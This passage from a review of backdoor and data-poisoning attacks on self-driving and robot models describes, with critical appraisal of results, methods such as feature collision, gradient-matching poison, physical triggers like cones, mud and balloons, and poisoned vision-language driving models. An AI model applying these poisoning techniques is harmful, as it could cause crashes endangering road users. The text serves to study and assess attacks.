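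‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The left-hand term is small when x has the same features as t, and the right-hand term is small when x looks like b. The number β sets the balance between them. Researchers call the result a feature collision.

Suppose t is a photograph of a particular fish and b is a photograph of a dog. The poisoned picture looks like the dog, so an honest labeller marks it "dog", but its features are close to those of the fish. Training shifts the boundary between the two classes until the poisoned picture falls on the dog side. The fish usually ends up there too, because its features are nearly the same. The attacker does this without changing any label or the photograph of the fish.

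The team ran this experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different target photograph and a single poisoned picture. Every attempt succeeded, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. However, the conditions were very favourable to the attack. The developer retrained only the last layer of an existing network, so the features stayed fixed. That layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poisoned one.

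When the researchers let all the layers train, a single poisoned picture changed the early layers instead of moving the boundary, until the poisoned dog had the features of a dog again. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned pictures and an additional technique to reach success rates of up to 60%, and it affected only one chosen photograph. It would be of little use against a driving model, because a car's camera never records exactly the same frame twice.

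A hidden-trigger attack extends the idea to a reusable trigger. The attacker calculates the features of stop signs with a sticker, then slightly alters pictures of speed-limit signs until their features match. The developer receives pictures of speed-limit signs that look normal, have the right label and show no sticker. After training, the network classifies a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign because it has learned to associate those features with that label. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) considers this more practical than earlier clean-label attacks because the trigger is not visible until the attacker uses it. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) uses the same method, feature collisions, against a speech classifier.

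Feature collision has the same weakness here as in the fish experiment, because it depends on the network's features staying fixed. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested two earlier clean-label methods, one of them a hidden-trigger attack, on networks trained from scratch. The methods had average success rates of 4.1% and 3.7%.

Souri and colleagues therefore worked with the changes that training makes to the network's weights. Training on a mislabelled picture with a visible trigger would push the weights towards the backdoor, so they looked for small changes to correctly labelled pictures that would push the weights in the same direction. They minimised 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions, so the value is zero when they coincide. They also retrained their own copy of the network several times during the search, because the useful direction changes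 as the network learns from the poison.

In the standard test, each pixel could change by at most 16 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The trigger was a small, colourful patch that appeared only at test time.

| Test | Share of training images poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 1% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10, fewer poisoned images | 0.1% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel changes limited to 8 levels | 1% | 37.3% |
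| CIFAR-10, attacker prepares the poison on a different network design | 1% | 29.9% |
| ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs) | 0.05% | 44.0% |

The first four rows are for poison prepared on ResNet-18. The fourth row gives the average for two other designs the developer might have used. Preparing the poison on several designs at once raised success to 53.6%, even when the developer's design was not among them.

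These experiments showed that a network can learn a trigger that no training image contains. But halving the permitted pixel change cut the attack's success by more than half. Souri and colleagues tested the smaller changes because earlier work had found that people can spot poisoned images at the usual limit. They also warn that results vary widely from one pair of classes to another, and that success on these standard photographs may not carry over to other datasets. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* finds that clean-label attacks usually require more computation, plus either detailed knowledge of the model or a substitute for its data.

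### A red light that turns green

Some self-driving systems clean up camera images before other components use them. A rain-removal network, for instance, trains on pairs of pictures, one with raindrops and one without, and learns to turn the rainy picture into the clear one. In *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, Ding, Tian and colleagues (2019) taught such a network an extra task by pasting a red traffic light into the rainy picture and a green one at the same place in the clear picture. The network learned to remove the rain and to turn the red light green.

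In the simplest version, which had no trigger, the network was trained to turn every red light green, so an ordinary test with a red light could have exposed the attack. A trojan version changed the light only if a cartoon pattern appeared with it. To teach this condition, the team added the pattern and changed the light's colour in about half of the poisoned image pairs. The other half had no pattern, and the light stayed the same. For both versions, the team poisoned 6.25% of the image pairs and tested the network on separate pictures from vehicle-mounted cameras.

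They measured the attack with SSIM, a standard score for how similar two images are, rather than with a success rate. They compared the light with the intended green light before and after processing. The relative gain in similarity was 65.6% without a trigger and 61.5% in the trojan version, which used the cartoon pattern as its trigger. The second figure means that the light in the output was about 2.6 times as similar to the green light as the original had been. For a speed-limit sign that the network was supposed to change from 30 to 80 km/h without a trigger, the gain was only 9.5%, but this figure is hard to interpret because the two signs differ by a single digit and are very similar to begin with. The quality of rain removal, also measured with SSIM, fell by less than 0.4% in all three cases.

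The trojan version clearly altered traffic lights in images, but the scores do not measure the share of red lights that a detector would have read as green. The test also did not include a planner or a moving car. That a repainted light would make a car drive through a junction is therefore an inference, though an alarming one if the rest of the system receives only the processed image.

The poison in this study is visible but easy to miss. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues placed lights where a model of human attention predicted viewers would not look, and the SSIM gain was still 64.0%. That experiment used the version without a cartoon trigger. A model's prediction about attention is also weaker evidence than a test with people, such as the one for warped images. The two pictures in each pair show the light in different colours, which anyone comparing them side by side could notice.

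Shuai and colleagues later used a similar mismatch to poison a driving world model. Each clip has four frames that the model receives and four that it learns to predict. They added the delivery rider only to the frames that the model receives, and adjusted the rider's position and size from frame to frame to match the movement of an oncoming vehicle. They left the frames to predict unaltered. An inspector who looked only at those frames would find nothing wrong, because the only error is that the rider disappears between the last frame the model receives and the first it learns to predict.

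Attacks on lane detection have also become harder to notice. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes earlier triggers as easy for both people and forensic software to spot, and generates natural-looking ones that make lanes disappear, shift or rotate in the model's output.

### Vehicle paths that look like normal driving

Trajectory prediction models use the recent positions of nearby vehicles and a map of the lanes to forecast where each vehicle will go. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues used one vehicle's recent movements, rather than part of an image, as the trigger.

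They began with a real recorded scene and chose the vehicle closest to the self-driving car. They altered its past path slightly, within the limits of how a car can physically move, and gave it a harmful future path, such as a turn towards the self-driving car. That future path would have looked wrong on the original map, so they bent the lanes to keep it on the road and pointed in the direction of the lane, which made the label appear correct. They chose the lane changes using the same matching of training directions as Souri and colleagues. They report that the path which later triggers the backdoor is not directly observable in the training data. When the attacker uses that path, it looks like a car driving in a slightly unusual way.

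The researchers poisoned 5% of the training examples in two public collections of real driving, nuScenes and Argoverse. They always prepared the poison on one model and tested it on another, so the attacker did not need to know the developer's design. They counted an attack as successful if the poisoned model's error on a triggered scene exceeded a clean model's error on the same scene by more than 1 metre. They chose 1 metre because a car 1.7 metres wide in the centre of a lane 3.7 metres wide has that much room on each side.

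The table gives average errors in metres for five of the 14 combinations they tried.

| Poisoned model | Model used to prepare the poison | Clean model, normal scenes | Poisoned model, normal scenes | Poisoned model, triggered scenes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | MMTransformer | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.67 | 91.1% |
| PGP | LaPred | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.67 | 74.2% |
| LaneGCN | TNT | 0.71 | 1.12 | 2.92 | 89.2% |
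| MMTransformer | TNT | 0.70 | 1.56 | 2.91 | 77.9% |
| TNT | HiVT | 0.95 | 2.09 | 2.83 | 88.2% |

The attack is most convincing against HiVT, whose error rose by 9 centimetres on normal scenes and almost fivefold with the trigger. The results in the bottom two rows are much less convincing because poisoning more than doubled those models' errors on normal scenes, which a developer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably have noticed. TNT's 88.2% is also a poor measure of a backdoor. The poisoned TNT was inaccurate everywhere, so its error could exceed a clean model's by a metre on many triggered scenes even if it didn't respond to the trigger.

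Comparing the model with a clean one on the same scene excludes errors that the odd path would have caused in any model. But the attack counts as successful if it causes a large error, even if the model doesn't predict the path that the attacker chose.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also varied the number of attacking vehicles from one to four and, separately, the poisoning rate from 5% to 50%. The reported success rates are identical in both experiments at every step, to two decimal places, in all four models tested. Only the starting point should match, so one set is probably a copying error, and neither is good evidence of a trend. A more informative test limited the attacker to half of the training set, which reduced success against HiVT from 91.1% to 86.1%.

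Physical constraints make the poisoned scenes plausible, but the study reports no test of whether people can spot them. An inspector might easily do so by comparing the altered lanes with a map of the real place. The scenes are also recordings, so the other vehicles do not react and the self-driving car never acts on the forecast. A forecast that is 3 metres wrong could cause an unnecessary swerve or a collision, or have no effect if the planner leaves enough room.

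*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* extends trajectory triggers from forecasting to driving decisions, testing them on five reinforcement learning agents trained on recorded data. It also notes that other drivers may accidentally set off triggers that resemble normal traffic. Simple poisoning caused many of these accidental activations, so the researchers added training examples that taught the agents to ignore paths other than the exact trigger.

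## Tests with everyday objects as triggers

Most of the image triggers in tests on recorded data were changes to a digital file. Someone attacking a car on the road can't edit its camera images, but can put a traffic cone by the roadside. A cone is easy to photograph from many distances and angles, and a passenger who notices it probably won't be suspicious. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives changing viewpoints as one reason why older triggers fail outdoors. A moving car's camera records the same patch of road from a new angle in every frame, so a fixed pattern that suits a still image can fail. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift in attacks on robots, from altered pixels to solid objects.

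The strength of a study's evidence depends on how the researchers presented the trigger object. The easiest test is to add the object to a recorded image with editing software. Photographing a real object also tests whether the trigger works under real light and through a real lens, and driving past it with a sensor adds changes in distance and angle. Only a test in which the poisoned model controls the vehicle shows whether the model's error affects the driving.

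### Cones and mud that move the lane markings

A lane detector takes a camera image and returns each lane boundary as a row of points, which other software can use to keep the car in its lane. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, were the first to plant a backdoor in a lane detector. Their trigger was two traffic cones close together in the next lane, one upright and one on its side. They chose this arrangement because it looks natural on a road but almost never occurs by chance, and they found no such pair in common traffic datasets. With less than 3% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded about 96% of the time on a public dataset.

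In one version of the attack, the poisoned images appear to contain no cones, and their labels look correct. Lane detectors usually shrink images before using them, and shrinking turns these images into a different scene, with cones and with lanes that don't match the label. A developer could see the mismatch by inspecting the resized images.

Han and colleagues also ran poisoned models on two unmanned vehicles. In one demonstration, a vehicle left its lane and hit a roadside bush. This is the only study in this section in which a poisoned model steered a vehicle. The crash shows that a wrongly detected lane can make a vehicle steer off course, but not how often this would happen.

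Cones work as triggers only if they stand in the right arrangement. Zhang, Liu and colleagues chose mud because it has no fixed shape. They trained lane detectors to respond to enough brown pixels anywhere in the image, so that splashes on the road or dirt on the lens could activate the backdoor. They report average success rates about 25 percentage points higher than those of earlier attacks.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, from August 2025, tested both mud and cones. It assumed an attacker who has the training data and knows which model the developer will use. The researchers used an image generator to add the object to 10% of the training images, at a spot on the road where the model was especially sensitive to change. The target action was to make the lanes disappear, shift them sideways by 60 pixels or rotate them by 9 degrees. The researchers attacked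 four models on two public datasets, TuSimple (motorway scenes) and CULane (busier city streets). The table gives their results for edited images with mud. Attack success is averaged over all three target actions for CULane, and over disappearance and shifting for TuSimple.

| Model | CULane: clean accuracy, honest / poisoned | CULane: attack success | TuSimple: clean accuracy, honest / poisoned | TuSimple: attack success |
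|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.0% / 74.2% | 76.4% | 96.8% / 95.7% | 90.8% |
| ADNet | 85.5% / 82.4% | 66.5% | 96.9% / 96.6% | 80.7% |
| SCNN | 69.8% / 68.8% | 70.7% | 93.8% / 92.3% | 93.5% |
| RESA | 79.0% / 77.4% | 73.4% | 96.8% / 96.7% | 95.4% |

The success percentage for disappearance is the share of lanes, not images, that vanished. For shifting and rotation, it is the share of lane points that landed within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them. This measure overstates the attack's success at rotation. In a lane that runs straight up the image, a 9-degree turn moves every point within about 125 pixels of the pivot by less than 20 pixels, so an unpoisoned model's points there would also count as successes.

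The elaborately painted mud improved the attack much more on some models than on others. For SCNN on CULane, a plain white square in the corner of the image succeeded 66.9% of the time, compared with 70.7% for mud, but for LaneATT the square succeeded only 46.7% of the time. The poisoning rate mattered less than the size of the mud. When the aim was to shift LaneATT's lanes, success was 64.3% with 1% of the images poisoned and 74.2% with 10%. (The paper equates 1% with 177 images, so the researchers probably trained on about a fifth of CULane's 88,000.) Reducing the mud from 40 by 40 pixels to 10 by 10 cut success from 74.2% to 32.2%, which suggests that a distant patch would have much less effect than a near one.

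The researchers photographed two types of real cone on four closed roads, by day and by night. The attack on LaneATT had a success rate of 57% on 100 cone photographs and 62% on 50 photographs of real mud. If each photograph counts as one trial, the true rates could plausibly be 47% to 67% for cones and 47% to 75% for mud, so the difference is little evidence that mud is the more effective trigger. Adding artificial rain, blur or obstructions to the cone photographs reduced the success rate to between 45% and 49%. The paper calls these drops slight, though the largest is about a fifth of the original rate.

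The photographs show that a model trained on painted objects can respond to real ones. However, the test did not include an unpoisoned LaneATT for comparison, which might also have made mistakes on unfamiliar roads. The model's output also did not steer a car. Lane-keeping software may smooth over errors that come and go between frames, so with a 57% success rate on separate photographs, a car could drift steadily into the next lane or barely change course.

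### Roof loads that hide a car

A lidar sensor records where its laser pulses bounce off its surroundings as a three-dimensional cloud of points. A solid object adds points to the cloud, so it can serve as a trigger. In 2022, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained detectors to miss any car with a particular object on its roof (*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*).

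In the basic attack, the researchers added the trigger object to cars in the training scans and deleted the boxes that labelled those cars. Because an inspector could easily notice an unlabelled car, they also designed a stealthier version that left every real car correctly labelled and put the object on fake ones. A fake car is a cluster of points that looks like a car to the detector but not to a person. When 50 people searched a sample of these scans for vehicles, they identified the fakes in only 13.5% of their observations.

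The first tests used KITTI, a public collection of driving scans, and a detector called PIXOR. When 14% of the training scans were poisoned and the trigger was a ball with a radius of 0.4 metres, PIXOR missed 92% of the cars carrying the ball after the basic attack and 75% after the stealthier one. Its detection rate for ordinary cars fell by 7 percentage points, which a developer with a good benchmark might have noticed. Even with 2% poisoned, both attacks hid more than half of the target cars. The basic attack also hid 83% of the target cars from another detector, PointPillars, and 63% from a third, VoxelNet.

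The team then mounted a lidar on a real car and drove it towards a black sedan, from 30 metres away to 5 metres.

| Object on the sedan's roof | Scans | Sedan missed, basic attack | Sedan missed, stealthier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo bag | 187 | 96% | 94% |
| Exercise ball | 130 | 97% | 89% |
| Cargo bag, with the sedan moving | 256 | 95% | 93% |
| Cardboard box instead of the bag | 194 | 76% | 68% |
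| Suitcase instead of the bag | 191 | 76% | 65% |

This is better evidence than any set of edited images, because a real sensor recorded real objects from a moving car. But it is less evidence than you would expect from the number of scans, because successive scans from one approach are very similar and the main tests all used the same sedan.

The test measured only detection, and the detector did not control the brakes. By a rough calculation, a car that relied on this detector alone might not brake in time. At 50 km/h, a car takes 1.8 seconds to go from 30 metres to 5 metres away from the sedan. If the lidar makes ten scans a second and the detector misses the sedan in 96% of them, it would register the sedan less than once, on average, during the approach. Many cars also have cameras, which would still show the sedan, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did not test a system that combines cameras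 and lidar.

### Balloons, graffiti and a change of language

Some experimental driving systems show a vision-language model the view from the car and ask it what to do. A conventional planner then converts the answer into control signals. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) attacked such models with a method they named BadVLMDriver. Their attacker supplies the finished model rather than secretly adding a few files to a developer's dataset.

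The team used editing software to add a traffic cone, balloon, football, rose or fire hydrant to driving images, and rewrote the matching answers to recommend sudden braking or sudden acceleration. They trained two general-purpose models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, on 3,000 of these examples and 3,000 normal ones. The normal examples taught the models when not to react. A model trained without them recommended the target action for at least 96% of ordinary images, which would have made the backdoor obvious.

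The attack's success rate ranged from 57% to 90% on edited versions of 1,000 images that the models had not seen in training, depending on the object, the action and the model. With a balloon as the trigger, LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration in 89.5% of tests and MiniGPT-4 in 78.7%. But the same software edited both the training and test images, so the models might have learned to recognise traces of editing instead of balloons.

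Ni and colleagues ran tests with photographs of real objects, some their own and some found online. The poisoned LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of the 100 photographs of people holding red balloons, so it had evidently learned to recognise balloons. The evidence for cones and footballs is weaker because there were only 25 photographs of each. Reported success rates in the photograph tests range from 65% to 92%, and some of them can't be exact, because a rate based on 25 photographs must be a multiple of 4%.

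The backdoor lowered LLaVA-1.5's scores by less than half a percentage point on two standard tests of answering questions about images. The study did not involve a vehicle or a planner, and a planner with its own obstacle detection might not carry out an instruction to accelerate towards a pedestrian.

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, from April 2026, describes an attack on two sizes of DriveVLM, a model that answers questions about a driving scene. The trigger combines graffiti on a wall, which an image generator added to the picture, with a question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. The researchers also trained models with each part alone as the trigger. The table gives success rates at three poisoning rates, and the average share of clean examples that wrongly produced the attacker's answer.

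| Model | Trigger | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | False activations (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Both parts | 75% | 85% | 100% | 0.19% |
| Base | Graffiti only | 10% | 15% | 65% | 0.86% |
| Base | Language only | 60% | 95% | 100% | 0.36% |
| Large | Both parts | 75% | 95% | 100% | 0.00% |
| Large | Graffiti only | 5% | 10% | 20% | 2.05% |
| Large | Language only | 95% | 90% | 100% | 0.00% |

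Most of the attack's effect came from changing the language of the question. For the larger model, this change was more effective alone than with graffiti, averaging 95% versus 90%. The attack is therefore less of a threat on the road than the paper's title suggests, because anyone can paint a wall, but the language of the question depends on the car's software or the person using it.

The samples also seem to have been small. Every success rate is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 triggered tests per setting. The false activation rates for the smaller model are consistent with sets of 180 to 195 clean examples. With 20 tests, a result of 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 91%. No false activations in 195 examples doesn't rule out a true rate of 1.5%.

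The paper argues that the backdoor improved the model's ordinary answers. In the smaller model, one score for word overlap with reference answers rose from 62.0 to 65.5 at the highest poisoning rate, but two other measures fell slightly. All the pictures were edited, and the attack counted as successful if the model gave the attacker's answer. The test did not measure what a car would have done with that answer.

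### Robot arms with 1% poisoned demonstrations

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack on robots rather than cars. It targeted vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and directly output a robot's movements. When the trigger object was on the table, the attack was meant to make the robot ignore its instruction, pick up that object and place it on a plate. This is harder than making the robot fail because it takes a long series of correct movements.

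The team poisoned 1% of the demonstrations, the recordings the robot learns from. In simulation, across four models and four sets of tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in an average of 78.2% of triggered trials. The better of two earlier attacks averaged 15.5% with the same share of demonstrations poisoned.

They also trained a model for a real robot arm, with 200 clean demonstrations and 2 poisoned ones for each of four tasks. The trigger was an extra blue cup. With the cup present, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its assigned task in 72. Those failures can't all be attributed to the trigger, because the poisoned model also failed in 32 of 80 trials without the cup.

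The model controlled the arm throughout, so this was a closed-loop test with a physical object, which is rare in research on cars. But the 1% figure covers only part of what the attacker needed. Huang and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the model and controls its training, and they adjusted the simulated object's surface, size and position to make it a stronger trigger. In one set of simulated tasks, the attack succeeded 20.4% of the time with the unadjusted object and 86.4% with the adjusted one. An attacker who could only slip two recordings into a developer's data would probably do much worse.

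The result has some relevance to driving because, as Li and colleagues note, developers are building vision-language-action models that plan a car's path. It suggests that a few examples can teach such a model a whole sequence of actions. It does not provide a success rate for cars, which move much faster and must handle other traffic. Huang and colleagues also did not test new environments, which cars encounter constantly.

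### When the object is there by chance

Traffic cones are common at roadworks, and children carry balloons. A backdoor triggered by such objects could cause a crash when no attacker is nearby, or expose the attack during ordinary testing. A rarer trigger would make accidental activation less likely, but it is harder to set up convincingly.

Han and colleagues chose a rare trigger, a pair of cones. The mud attack from 2024 has a much more common trigger, since cars often get dirty.

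The 2025 lane-detection study is harder to interpret. It found no mud-like textures in its clean data and cone-like shapes in only 129 images. It compared these shapes with its triggers using a visual similarity score, and reports a false-positive rate "as low as 8.2%" on ordinary images. If that is a share of all frames, the backdoor would activate by accident about once every 12 frames, and any test drive would reveal it. If it is a share of the 129 images with cone-like shapes, it amounts to about 11 images. The description fits a test of the similarity score better than a count of the lane detector's errors. If that reading is right, the rate of accidental activation remains unknown.

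In the lidar road tests, the researchers used a cardboard box and a suitcase to show that an attacker need not match the original trigger exactly. The results also show that a detector trained to ignore a car with one type of cargo bag will often ignore a car with other luggage on its roof, as many family cars have in summer. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues added as many correctly labelled examples of loaded cars as there were poisoned scans, the share of missed cars fell only from 94% to 77%.

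Ni and colleagues report false activation rates of 0% to 3.7%, but they measured how often the model recommends the target action on the original images, before adding any trigger object. The rates therefore do not cover the case of an innocent passer-by with a balloon, for which the balloon photographs are better evidence. The model could not distinguish an attacker holding a balloon from anyone else holding one, so the 92% success rate on those photographs is also, in effect, the rate of accidental activation.

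Even the low rates would add up over a drive. LLaVA-1.5 with the balloon backdoor recommended sudden acceleration for 1.1% of images without an added balloon. If a car queried the model once a second and each answer had an independent 1.1% chance of this error, it would recommend sudden acceleration about 40 times an hour. MiniGPT-4's rate for the same trigger and action was 0.0%, so its backdoor would be much harder to detect from such errors.

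A developer can look for accidental activations by testing a model on scenes with many ordinary roadside objects, varied in number, position and angle. Loaded roof racks and balloons are easy to include, but the tests might never include a specific arrangement such as a fallen cone beside an upright one at the edge of the next lane.

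## Tests in driving simulators

Han and colleagues let a poisoned lane detector steer a real vehicle, but few researchers can afford to crash cars repeatedly. In a simulator, they can run the same drive hundreds of times, with and without the trigger, and count how often the car leaves the road. In the attacks below, the poison came from recordings, from objects or vehicles in the virtual scene, or from an attacker who ran the training, and none depended on tampering with the simulator.

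### A slight right turn that leaves the track

Liu and colleagues tested their billboard trigger in the Udacity simulator in 2018. They retrained a published steering model to turn slightly right whenever a billboard with a particular image was in view, then put the billboard at several places beside the track. Steering values in this simulator run from −1 to 1. The retrained model's squared steering error was 0.018 on ordinary images, the same as before the attack, and 0.393 with the billboard in view. The car turned right at the billboards until it left the track.

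If those figures are averages per image, the typical steering error rose from about 0.13 to 0.63, which is more than a slight turn. This conversion is uncertain because the paper calls the measure a sum of squared errors. The paper illustrates the crash with a video and a few snapshots but doesn't report the number of runs, so the experiment shows that the attack can take a car off the track but not how often it does.

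A small steering error can cause a crash because its effects build up. Suppose a car with 2.7 metres between its axles is travelling at 50 km/h with its front wheels pointing 1 degree too far to the right. The car turns at about 5 degrees per second, and its sideways displacement after t seconds is roughly ½vωt², where v is its speed and ω its rate of turn in radians per second. That comes to 6 millimetres after a tenth of a second, 0.6 metres after one second and 2.5 metres after two. A car with a metre to spare on each side would leave its lane in about 1.3 seconds.

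A test on recorded images would miss this. Each image would add the same 1-degree error to the score, because the next recorded image comes from a car that is still in the middle of its lane.

Errors also tend to grow in models trained by imitation learning. The training recordings mostly show the road from the middle of the lane, so a model that has drifted to the edge receives images unlike those it learned from. But if the billboard leaves view after a few frames and the model can recover from small deviations, it steers back towards the middle. The damage therefore depends on how long the trigger stays in view and on where the car is at the time.

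### The same trigger at different moments

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, measured how much a trigger's effect depends on when it appears. They used Car Racing, a simple game with small images and five actions: accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right and do nothing. As the trigger, they pasted a tiny red square into the corner of some images in which the recorded driver had accelerated. They left every recorded action unchanged.

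Altering 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, was enough to make the trained model accelerate for 96% of images with the square, compared with 31% without it. Its average score in ordinary driving was 839, against 841 for a model trained on clean data.

Correct labels made Barni and colleagues' attack on traffic signs much less reliable, and the difference from the driving attack may be due to the task. A 50 km/h sign is recognisable without the added stripes, but a single picture of a track often doesn't show whether the driver accelerated. Acceleration made up about 46% of the recorded actions, and the red square predicted it perfectly, so a model could reduce its training error by using the square. When the researchers put the square on every acceleration image, the model failed at ordinary driving, presumably because it had no examples of accelerating without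 the square.

To test timing, they allowed 100 uses of the trigger per run. At random moments, these lowered the average score only from 833 to 795. In the other version, they used the trigger when the model was confident that some action other than accelerating was right. They measured confidence by entropy,

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the probability that the model gives to action a. H is zero when all the probability is on one action, as it might be in a sharp bend. (The paper's conclusion describes these as moments of high uncertainty, but the method selects the opposite.) The average score fell to −4,732. The standard error over 100 runs was 1,179, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 12,000, so a number of disastrous runs probably account for most of the fall. With a patch of grey noise instead of the red square, the well-timed trigger lowered the score from 858 to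 577.

This attacker edits the camera image and reads the model's probabilities as it drives. Someone standing beside a road could not do this, so the result is more useful as a warning to testers than as an example of a roadside attack. A developer who tested suspicious objects only on straight, empty roads could conclude that a backdoor was harmless, because accelerating there has almost no consequences.

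### Billboards that match the traffic lights

Billboards can also poison a dataset without anyone altering the files. *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) studies an attack on a network that classifies traffic lights as red, yellow or green. In CARLA, the network's accuracy was 99.57% in the town where it was trained but only 65.51% in a second town, where the lights look different. A developer would therefore have good reason to collect new data in the second town and retrain the network.

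While the developer's car collects that data, the attacker runs electronic billboards beside some of the lights. Each billboard shows a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. A human labels every light with its actual colour. Once the retrained cars are on the road, the attacker changes which picture goes with which colour.

The pictures alone did little harm. A network retrained without billboards scored 98.25% on test images that contained billboards. The table shows the results for networks retrained with billboards, after the pictures had changed places.

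| Lights with billboards during retraining (of 37) | Accuracy at those lights | Accuracy across the town |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 5 | 69% | 75% |
| 9 | 64% | 73% |
| 18 | 62% | 63% |
| 37 | 33.89% | – |

The right-hand column includes lights that had no billboard during retraining, so the network had learned something about the pictures, not just about particular junctions. Moving the billboards a few metres made little difference. Retraining only the last layers, as developers often do, weakened the attack. With 18 poisoned lights, accuracy at those lights was 73.7% instead of 62.4%.

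With all 37 lights poisoned, the network did about as well as random guessing among three colours. It still did not rely entirely on the billboard pictures. Each picture now appeared with a different colour from before, so a network that used only the pictures would have got every answer wrong.

Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the network made. Patel and colleagues describe testing a swap in which a red light appeared with the fish, which had meant yellow, and a yellow light appeared with the dog, which had meant green. A network that followed the pictures would have read red as yellow, yellow as green and green as red. It would not have read red as green, the mistake most likely to send a car into crossing traffic. The paper's general description of the attack does include a swap that would cause that mistake.

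All these figures come from a classifier run on images that a simulated car recorded at 60 per second. The classifier did not control the car. A planner that combined many readings during an approach might correct scattered errors, but would be less able to correct one that persisted in every frame. The attack is also difficult to carry out, because billboards must be synchronised with the lights while the developer is collecting data.

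### Other vehicles as the trigger

Unlike a billboard, a car can be driven up to the attacker's target. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) used this idea against cars meant to prevent traffic jams. In an earlier experiment on a real circular track, drivers told to keep a constant speed produced waves of stopping and starting without any accident or obstacle. Later experiments showed that one suitably controlled automated car can remove such waves.

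Researchers used reinforcement learning in the SUMO simulator to train a car to smooth out waves of congestion on one-lane and two-lane circuits, then retrained it on a mixture of normal and malicious examples. The trigger was a specific combination of the speeds and positions of nearby vehicles, which a malicious driver can partly control. In the congestion attack, the automated car brakes and accelerates so that the waves return. In the insurance attack, it speeds up and hits the vehicle in front. The backdoor reduced the normal reward by at most 1%.

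Wang and colleagues define success with a tolerance. If M(x) is the model's action for a triggered observation x, and y(x) is the action the attacker wants, they require

P(‖M(x) − y(x)‖ > ε) < δ

The action should miss its target by more than ε with a probability below δ. The triggers are also chosen to resemble ordinary traffic data, so that poisoned examples do not stand out. As with a trigger made of traffic cones, ordinary traffic might therefore produce one by chance. The small loss of reward suggests that this rarely did much harm on the simulated circuits, which offer far less variety than a public motorway.

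A sequence of movements is less likely to occur by accident than a single arrangement of cars. In *Don't Watch Me*, Yu and Liu (2022) used a short series of manoeuvres as the trigger. For instance, the attacker's car starts ahead of the victim in the next lane, moves in front of it while speeding up, holds its speed, then moves back and slows down. The victim is then meant to crash into any vehicle within a set time.

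These tests used a simplified traffic simulator called highway-env, which supplies each car's position, speed and heading as numbers. They compared networks with a memory of earlier moments, networks with attention (which gives more weight to the vehicles that matter most) and networks with both. In this table of attack success rates, the paired figures are for two different triggers on the highway.

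| Network | Highway | Two-lane overtaking | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and attention | 100%, 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Memory only | 39%, 33% | 64% | 79% |
| Attention only | 4%, 5% | 0% | 31% |

These success rates are more informative than most because success means an actual collision, but they still need to be compared with crash rates in runs without a trigger. In the roundabout, the poisoned attention-only network crashed in 36% of those runs, so its 31% success rate may have little to do with the backdoor. The network with both features also crashed there in 24% of runs without a trigger. But after a trigger it crashed within 1.8 seconds on average, in runs that could last 40 seconds, so coincidence cannot explain much of its 98.5% success rate.

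The low figures without memory make sense because the trigger is a series of events, and its last moment may look like any other car slowing down in the next lane. The same memory that improved the network's ordinary driving let it learn the trigger. The backdoor changed the normal reward of the network with both features by at most 3.1%.

Yu and Liu assume an attacker who runs the whole training process and can replace the reward after a trigger with one for closing in on the car ahead and for colliding. They tried two detection methods on 24,000 recorded moments, of which 494 were poisoned. Both methods look for differences between poisoned and clean examples in the network's internal activity, and both failed. The methods examine one moment at a time, while the evidence of this trigger is spread over several.

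### Teaching a model what is not the trigger

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (NeurIPS 2025) gives the attacker less power. The attacker, who works at an outside company that annotates driving data, can change the recorded actions and rewards but does not know or control how the developer will train the model.

The researchers used the MetaDrive simulator and three triggers involving two cars. In the simplest, the cars overtake the victim at the same time. In another, one car brakes suddenly while the other overtakes. The triggers are meant to make the victim turn sharply left or brake hard.

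The researchers described such movements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, to avoid plotting every position by hand. A typical statement is that car i must be inside region R at some point between times t₁ and t₂. Software gives each simulated path a positive score if it satisfies the statement and a negative score if it does not. The researchers varied the cars' starting positions and speeds until every score was positive.

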